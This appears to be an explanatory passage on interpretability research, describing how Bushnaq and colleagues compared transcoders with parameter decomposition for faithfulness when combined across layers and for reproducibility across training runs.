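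Explanations of separate layers may also fail to combine into an accurate account of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of their model's four MLP blocks. Replacing a single block raised the prediction loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99, not much more than the sum of the four separate increases. Replacing all four with transcoders that were trained together raised the loss by as little as 0.32. But when each of these received the original model's activations instead of the others' output, the increase was 1.6 to 2.2. They had learned to compensate for one another's errors, so they were consistent with each other without each accurately describing its own block. With the parameter components, the increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all these tests.

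Parameter decomposition also gives different components when it is trained again from a different random start. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each component with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained components score 0.01. Grouping related components across layers raised it only to 0.32. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more reproducible. On a measure that compares only the directions along which features write, separate transcoders scored 0.81, cross-layer transcoders 0.61 and parameter components 0.48.

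Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. Two teams that start from different decompositions could each merge their explanations without conflict and still disagree about the parts. But both sets of components add up to the same weights, so for any prompt, each team could sum the components it considers important and compare its result with the other's. For example, the two ways of splitting the unchanged pair (x, y) share no components, but their sums are identical on an input that needs all of them.
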